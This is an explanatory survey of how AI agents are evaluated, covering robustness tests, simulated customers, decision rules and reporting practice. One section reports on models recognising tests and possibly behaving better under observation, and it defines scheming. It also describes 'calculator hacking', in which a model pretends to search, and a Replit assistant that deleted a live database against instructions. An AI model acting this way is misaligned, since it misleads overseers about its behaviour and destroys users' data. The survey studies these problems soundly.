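HAL mostly compared agents in working environments. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately disturbed those environments. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA and on 26 TAU-bench tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. They ran each task five times under normal conditions, then tried three kinds of change:

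- They made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
- They renamed tool parameters and altered the format of dates and other data.
- They gave the agent five paraphrases of each request.

For each change, robustness is

the smaller of 1 and (accuracy after the change / accuracy before it).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, the ratio of the two results. Because the measure is capped at 1, chance makes agents look slightly less robust than they are. An unaffected agent loses points when it happens to do a little worse on the second test but gains none when it does a little better.

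Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some handled paraphrases much better than others. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that technical failures caused less trouble than wording. Retrying may explain part of this. Suppose a run needs ten tool calls and each has a 20% chance of a brief failure. Only 11% of runs would avoid every failure, but an agent that tries each call up to three times would complete all ten in 92% of runs. Retrying would not help with a lasting fault, such as a password that no longer works, so these results don't show that agents can handle every kind of tool failure.

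The study also measured whether agents gave the same result each time. If p is the share of successful tries at a task, outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)².

Consistency on a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent with an even chance of solving each task has a consistency of 0, although both have a success rate of 50%. With only five tries per task, the estimate tends to be too high, and the second agent would score about 0.2 on average.

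Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to approach a task. Smaller models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent. Reports should therefore show consistency next to pass^k, which gives no credit for failure.

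Overall, reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the result may be out of date for the current leading models. Each benchmark had only one scaffold, so the study could not test whether a different scaffold would have made the same model more reliable.

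### Simulated customers and real ones

TAU-bench and many similar benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. This makes thousands of conversations affordable, but it assumes that agents do about as well with the simulated customer as with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by replacing the simulated customer with 451 people. The GPT-5.2-based agent and the 165 tasks stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%.

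The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to provide all the details at once, while people often began with a vague request and added information when asked. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent made a mistake, people complained more, while simulated customers more often suggested another approach.

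More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. In a small trial, telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Agents succeeded less often with models trained specifically to imitate users than with real people, probably because those models had trouble following the details of the task.

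The choice of model to simulate the user also affects the agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on TAU-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then selected 18 tasks of varying difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five tries with a simulated customer. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Luck could explain part of the rise from 0% to 31%, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged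 68% over all the retail tasks, so luck is more likely to have made these tasks look too hard than too easy. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

The agent also did better with some groups of people than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were too small to be statistically clear. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal the gap between dialects.

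These studies are strong evidence that simulation can misstate an agent's success rate, but weaker evidence about rankings, because each compared people with simulators mainly for a single agent. The ranking could change if some agents rely more than others on customers who volunteer all the details. Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

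### When a model recognises the test

A test is itself a context, and many models can tell one from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it records of tests and real conversations and asking which is which. They summarise the answers as the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Li and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. Their own 2026 study used newer records and found values of 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each had the highest value among their company's models.

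Asking a model directly measures what it can recognise, but the model may not think about the question during ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured both for GPT-5.2. The last column gives the share of records in which the model's written reasoning considered how others might be overseeing or grading it.

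| Source of the records | GPT-5.2 calls it a test when asked | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with those of the developer or user. The model often recognised tests by simple features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it took for tests came from people informally testing ChatGPT or wanting help with schoolwork.

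A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that produces readable explanations of a model's internal activity. Signs that Claude believed it was being tested appeared in these explanations for 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on its website. They also appeared 16% of the time on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The explanations may be wrong in individual cases, but such errors would not easily explain the large difference between tests and real use.

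In some cases, models have come to mention being tested more often in their reasoning. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also reports a significantly higher rate for Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that such rates may be unreliable, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

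*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises two conflicting results on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. One study of open-weight reasoning models found that explicit thoughts about being tested had little causal effect on their answers. Another found that such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that where models do behave better under test, a safety score is an optimistic upper limit. Safety rankings could also change if some models adjust their behaviour more than others.

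### Replaying real conditions

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies, and used the counts to forecast how often each would occur after the model's release.

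As the table above shows, GPT-5.2 found replayed conversations about as natural as real ones. This was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in those conversations. A new model would continue from another model's replies, which might look less natural to it.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, replaying correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7 of them. For GPT-5.4, however, replaying was more accurate than a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate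 was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the replay system and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files, accounts and databases. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impossible, and running an unreleased agent on the live versions could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' responses in coding work by OpenAI employees. They gave it a copy of the code from the right date, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services. A second copy of GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of real and simulated records and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information,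 that figure was 11.6%. A different judge might detect flaws that both copies of GPT-5.4 miss.

### Monitoring after release

Replayed conversations come from the past, but people may use a new agent in new ways. Monitoring the agent after release shows the actual mix of users, tools and requests, including combinations that no tester thought of. It can also reveal gradual changes, such as a provider replacing a model or a company reorganising its database.

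Monitoring can also find failures that are too rare to show up reliably in tests. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million. A service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures, and its operator could find them if the monitoring recognised them.

The disadvantage is that these failures happen to real users. Suppose an agent deletes important data once in 1,000 jobs. The operator would need about 3,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and would probably have suffered several deletions by then. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a test on a copy of the database, the same mistake would have done almost no harm. Testers can also create the dangerous situation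 on purpose instead of waiting for it.

Monitoring is also a poor way to compare agents because different agents may get different work. If a company sends its hardest cases to its best agent, that agent may have the highest failure rate. The operator can prevent this by assigning jobs at random, but only where a failure by the weaker agent would be acceptable.

How much testing an agent needs before release depends on what happens to its mistakes. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a good programming assistant if a person reviews its work before using it. If the same agent issues refunds without review, every failure reaches a customer. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before such an agent leaves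 a closed trial.

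## How should results from many settings inform one decision?

To choose an agent based on results from many settings, a buyer needs a decision rule that turns several scores per agent into one choice. Sensible rules can lead to different choices from the same results. In the earlier invented example, agent A scores 0.90, 0.40 and 0.40 in three settings, and agent B scores 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70.

### Four decision rules

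| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use, weights 80/10/10 | 0.80 | 0.74 | A |
| Expected use, equal weights | 0.57 | 0.72 | B |
| Worst case | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.15 | B |
| Choice per setting | 0.90 in setting 1 | 0.70 in settings 2 and 3 | Both |

Weighting by expected use gives each setting a weight equal to its share of the buyer's work, so it favours A only if the first setting makes up more than two thirds of that work. The worst-case rule favours B and can be applied without knowing the shares.

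Minimax regret doesn't need shares either. An agent's regret in a setting is

regret = (best score of any available agent there) − (its own score),

and the rule picks the agent whose largest regret is smallest. A buyer who chooses A gives up nothing in the first setting but 0.30 in each of the others. A buyer who chooses B gives up at most 0.15.

The worst-case rule and minimax regret would lead to different choices if the buyer added a fourth setting that was hard for both agents, with scores of 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. A would then have the better worst case because of a small lead in a setting where both usually fail, but B would still have the smaller maximum regret. One weakness of regret is that it depends on which other agents are available. A new agent that scored 0.95 in the first setting would raise B's maximum regret from 0.15 to 0.20, even though B's own scores had not changed.

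A buyer who can use both agents may not have to choose between them. With weights of 80/10/10, sending the first kind of work to A and the rest to B gives an average of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for A alone. But a person or program has to recognise the setting before the work starts. If a fraction e of each kind of job goes to the wrong agent, the average is 0.86 − 0.18e, so the combination beats A alone if e is less than a third. Running two agents may also cost more than running one.

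### Estimating the weights

A company can estimate its weights by taking a random sample of past jobs and counting how many belong to each setting. If 70 out of 100 belong to the first setting, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below the two thirds that A needs. With 700 out of 1,000, the standard error is 1.4 points and the case for A is much stronger.

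Past jobs also reflect the tools people had at the time. If employees have learned that their current agent can't handle spreadsheets, the records will contain few spreadsheet jobs, but employees would give more of them to a better agent.

Turning records into tests can distort the mix further. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions between developers and agents, filtered 76,155 records down to 281 test cases. This filtering removes jobs that software can't score, so a company should estimate its weights before filtering. When the same procedure was applied to later records, the first cleaning step kept 30% of them, down from 53%. The records had evidently changed, which is a reason to update weights regularly.

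If a benchmark's mix differs from the buyer's, the buyer can reweight its published results. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in this case is

weight of a test task = (its setting's share of real use) / (its setting's share of the test).

Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks from the first setting and 10 from each of the other two, but the buyer's work is 30% in the first setting and 35% in each of the others. To match that split, each of the 80 tasks gets a weight of 0.375 and each of the other 20 gets 3.5. A's average becomes 0.55 and B's becomes 0.715.

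Those 20 tasks now carry 70% of the total weight, so luck on them matters much more. By the usual estimate, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), the 100 tasks are now only as informative as 39 equally weighted ones. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) recommends checking how well past records overlap with the intended use before trusting any reweighted estimate. Its cut-offs did not hold in an outside check, so buyers can't rely on a ready-made threshold.

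A buyer with no records might use equal weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue formally for this default in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place tasks on a scale of difficulty and assume that the average difference between two models over the scale is known, but not where on the scale the models differ. Under these assumptions, only equal weighting of the whole scale guarantees that the measured difference is at least that average.

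The argument is harder to apply to settings because work has no natural division into equal parts. If the first setting were split into five subtypes, five of the seven settings would favour A, which would be enough to put it ahead under equal weights.

### Settings that nobody tested

Reweighting can't make up for a setting that is missing from the test. The test has no scores from that setting, and the formula would divide by the setting's share of the test, which is zero.

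The buyer can still work out limits on each agent's overall score. Suppose that 20% of a company's work belongs to an untested fourth setting and the rest divides equally among the three tested ones. A's overall score could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, and B's from 0.57 to 0.77. These ranges overlap, but the tested work gives B an overall lead of 0.12, so A could catch up only by beating B by 0.60 in the untested setting. If that seems implausible, the buyer can choose B without another test. If half the work were untested, A could catch up by beating B by 0.15 there.

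Benchmarks can also have gaps in difficulty within a single kind of task. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every task in 25 benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's range to run from 0 to 1. Eight benchmarks had a gap, meaning a range of difficulty with no tasks, at least 0.10 long. The longest gap in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was 0.165. If a model improves only on problems within a gap, its score may not change, and they prove that rerunning the existing problems, however many times, is not guaranteed to detect the improvement. They also had a language model rewrite problems to fill the gaps. Adding three new problems per benchmark reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

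Benchmarks also leave out whole kinds of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations and found that they covered only 56.5% of the work domains. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most work in both fields is digital. Adding tasks doesn't necessarily widen coverage. SWE-bench covers 13% of the domains with 2,294 tasks, while GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, covers 48% with 220. A law firm could not get a useful forecast by reweighting these benchmarks, because the result would depend almost entirely on the few examples that involve legal work.

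### When to use the average and when the worst case

The average is the right guide when an agent does many small jobs and people can easily reverse its mistakes. With the 80/10/10 mix, A would succeed about 60 more times than B over 1,000 drafts that somebody checks.

Costly failures do not necessarily call for the worst-case rule. If the buyer knows roughly how often they happen and what they cost, the average can include those costs. Suppose a failure in the third setting costs k times as much as a failure elsewhere. With the 80/10/10 mix, the expected cost per job is

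0.14 + 0.06k for A and 0.23 + 0.03k for B,

so B is the cheaper choice once k exceeds 3.

The worst-case rule is more useful when the buyer can't estimate how often a rare failure happens, or couldn't recover from one. After a hundred runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which may be far too high for an agent that controls bank transfers.

The rule also suits work with adversaries such as fraudsters, who could bring all their cases to the second setting, where A is weak, and cut A's success rate to 0.40 whatever the earlier mix was. Nash averaging weights tasks as such an opponent would. Without an adversary, the rule can be far too cautious, since it would choose B even if 99% of the work belonged to the first setting. Minimax regret is a reasonable compromise for a buyer who has no weights for the settings and expects no adversary.

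The buyer can also decide not to use an agent for some of the work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are less reliable. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average weighted by length is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts each span once would therefore understate the risk to people crossing the bridge.

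In Gans's model, the average squared error on a span of length X is X/6. Using the AI is worth 1 − error/q, and not using it is worth 0, where q is smaller when mistakes do more harm. If q is 1, someone who uses the AI for every task loses an average of 0.13 per task (1 − 6.8/6), because the average task falls in a span of length 6.8. Someone who uses it only on the short spans, which have length 2 and contain 20% of the tasks, gains an average of 0.13 per task (0.2 × (1 − 2/6)). These results assume that tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. If developers have made their models most reliable where people use them most, users will encounter long spans less often than these results assume.

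### Predicting success task by task

A buyer who wants to use an agent only where it is reliable has to recognise suitable tasks in advance. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) tried to do this with results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for rewards in a simulated arena. They described 99 simple tasks by features such as the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of or behind the agent. They then used part of the results from 68 agents to forecast the rest.

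Forecasts based only on each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% for forecasts that also used the task features. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of using the task features, because the first set of forecasts seems to have been drawn at random, with the agent's average as the probability of success. The mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, which avoids this problem, fell only from 0.176 to 0.148.

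The features were still informative about individual agents. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates, but Juohmaru did well whenever rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's failures were largely unpredictable. A buyer could safely give Juohmaru tasks of that kind.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. They then used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

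A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, so it should usually answer a question with a demand of 2 correctly if the question's other demands are also low. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with about that demand, but 13.3% on a much more demanding set.

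For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a program to forecast from a question's demands whether the model would succeed. They measured AUROC, which is how often the program gave a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Using a model's average score as the forecast gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same forecast. The program's AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on withheld tasks and 0.75 on withheld benchmarks. The study's 2025 preprint attributes the decline mainly to training questions that covered too few combinations of demands, so missing coverage is a problem for this method too.

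Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer questions correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama. The study tested models without agent scaffolds and had few questions at the highest levels, so the scales would need extending for today's best agents.

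Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, made forecasts for coding agents with the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)).

Researchers estimated each task's difficulty from its description, code, tests and solution. After training on three benchmarks, their best method had an AUROC of 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, a benchmark where agents make programs run faster. Forecasts based only on each model's success rate scored 0.57 and 0.64.

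Pooling results from many agents lets a forecaster score above the usual AUROC baseline of 0.5 just by knowing which agents are strong, so that baseline doesn't apply. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715 on data from 17 agent benchmarks. They therefore compared predicted and measured difficulty directly. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the training data included similar tasks but only 0.23 for unfamiliar benchmarks.

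A formula that gives each agent a single ability score also can't help a buyer divide work between A and B, because it predicts that the stronger agent will do better on every task. For the same reason, it ranks models in the same order in every scaffold, although Claude and OpenAI models did best in different scaffolds on Online Mind2Web. To divide the work, the buyer needs either a formula with several abilities per agent, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, or separate results for each setting.

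### What evaluators need to publish

Readers can apply their own weights only if evaluators publish more than a total. A single formula, such as the predictive-validity score, imposes the same weights on every reader. At a minimum, evaluators should publish a score for each setting. The most useful format has one row per attempt, listing the task, setting, agent and outcome. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) also argues for releasing such item-level data, partly so others can reuse expensive evaluations.

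Item-level results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two agents solve 60% and 64% of the same 200 tasks. With only the totals, a reader would treat the results as independent and estimate a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference. If the item-level results show that the agents differed on only 16 tasks, 12 of which favoured the second agent, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the 4-point lead is twice the standard error instead of smaller than it. Evaluators who need to keep their tasks secret can still publish item-level results by replacing each task's text with a code number and ratings of the task's demands.

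Reports of uncertainty should include the number of attempts per task, since one success in one attempt and ten in ten both give a success rate of 100%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the related point that a pass rate alone doesn't show how precise the estimate of the underlying probability is.

Readers also need to know which tasks share a source. Xu and colleagues suggest resampling whole code projects as a check on SWE-bench Verified, because tasks from the same project may be easy or hard for similar reasons. If its 500 tasks were split evenly across the 12 projects and results within a project had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of a 79.2% score would rise from 1.8 to about 3.2 points.

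Evaluators should list the settings they left out, such as other languages, longer jobs or unreliable tools, so that readers can estimate how much of their own work is untested. They should also disclose any tuning done before the test, including how many variants the developers tried and which tasks the developers could see. If A's 0.90 in the first setting came from overfitting to that setting, and A would score only 0.70 on a buyer's own work, B would be better in all three settings and all four rules would choose it.
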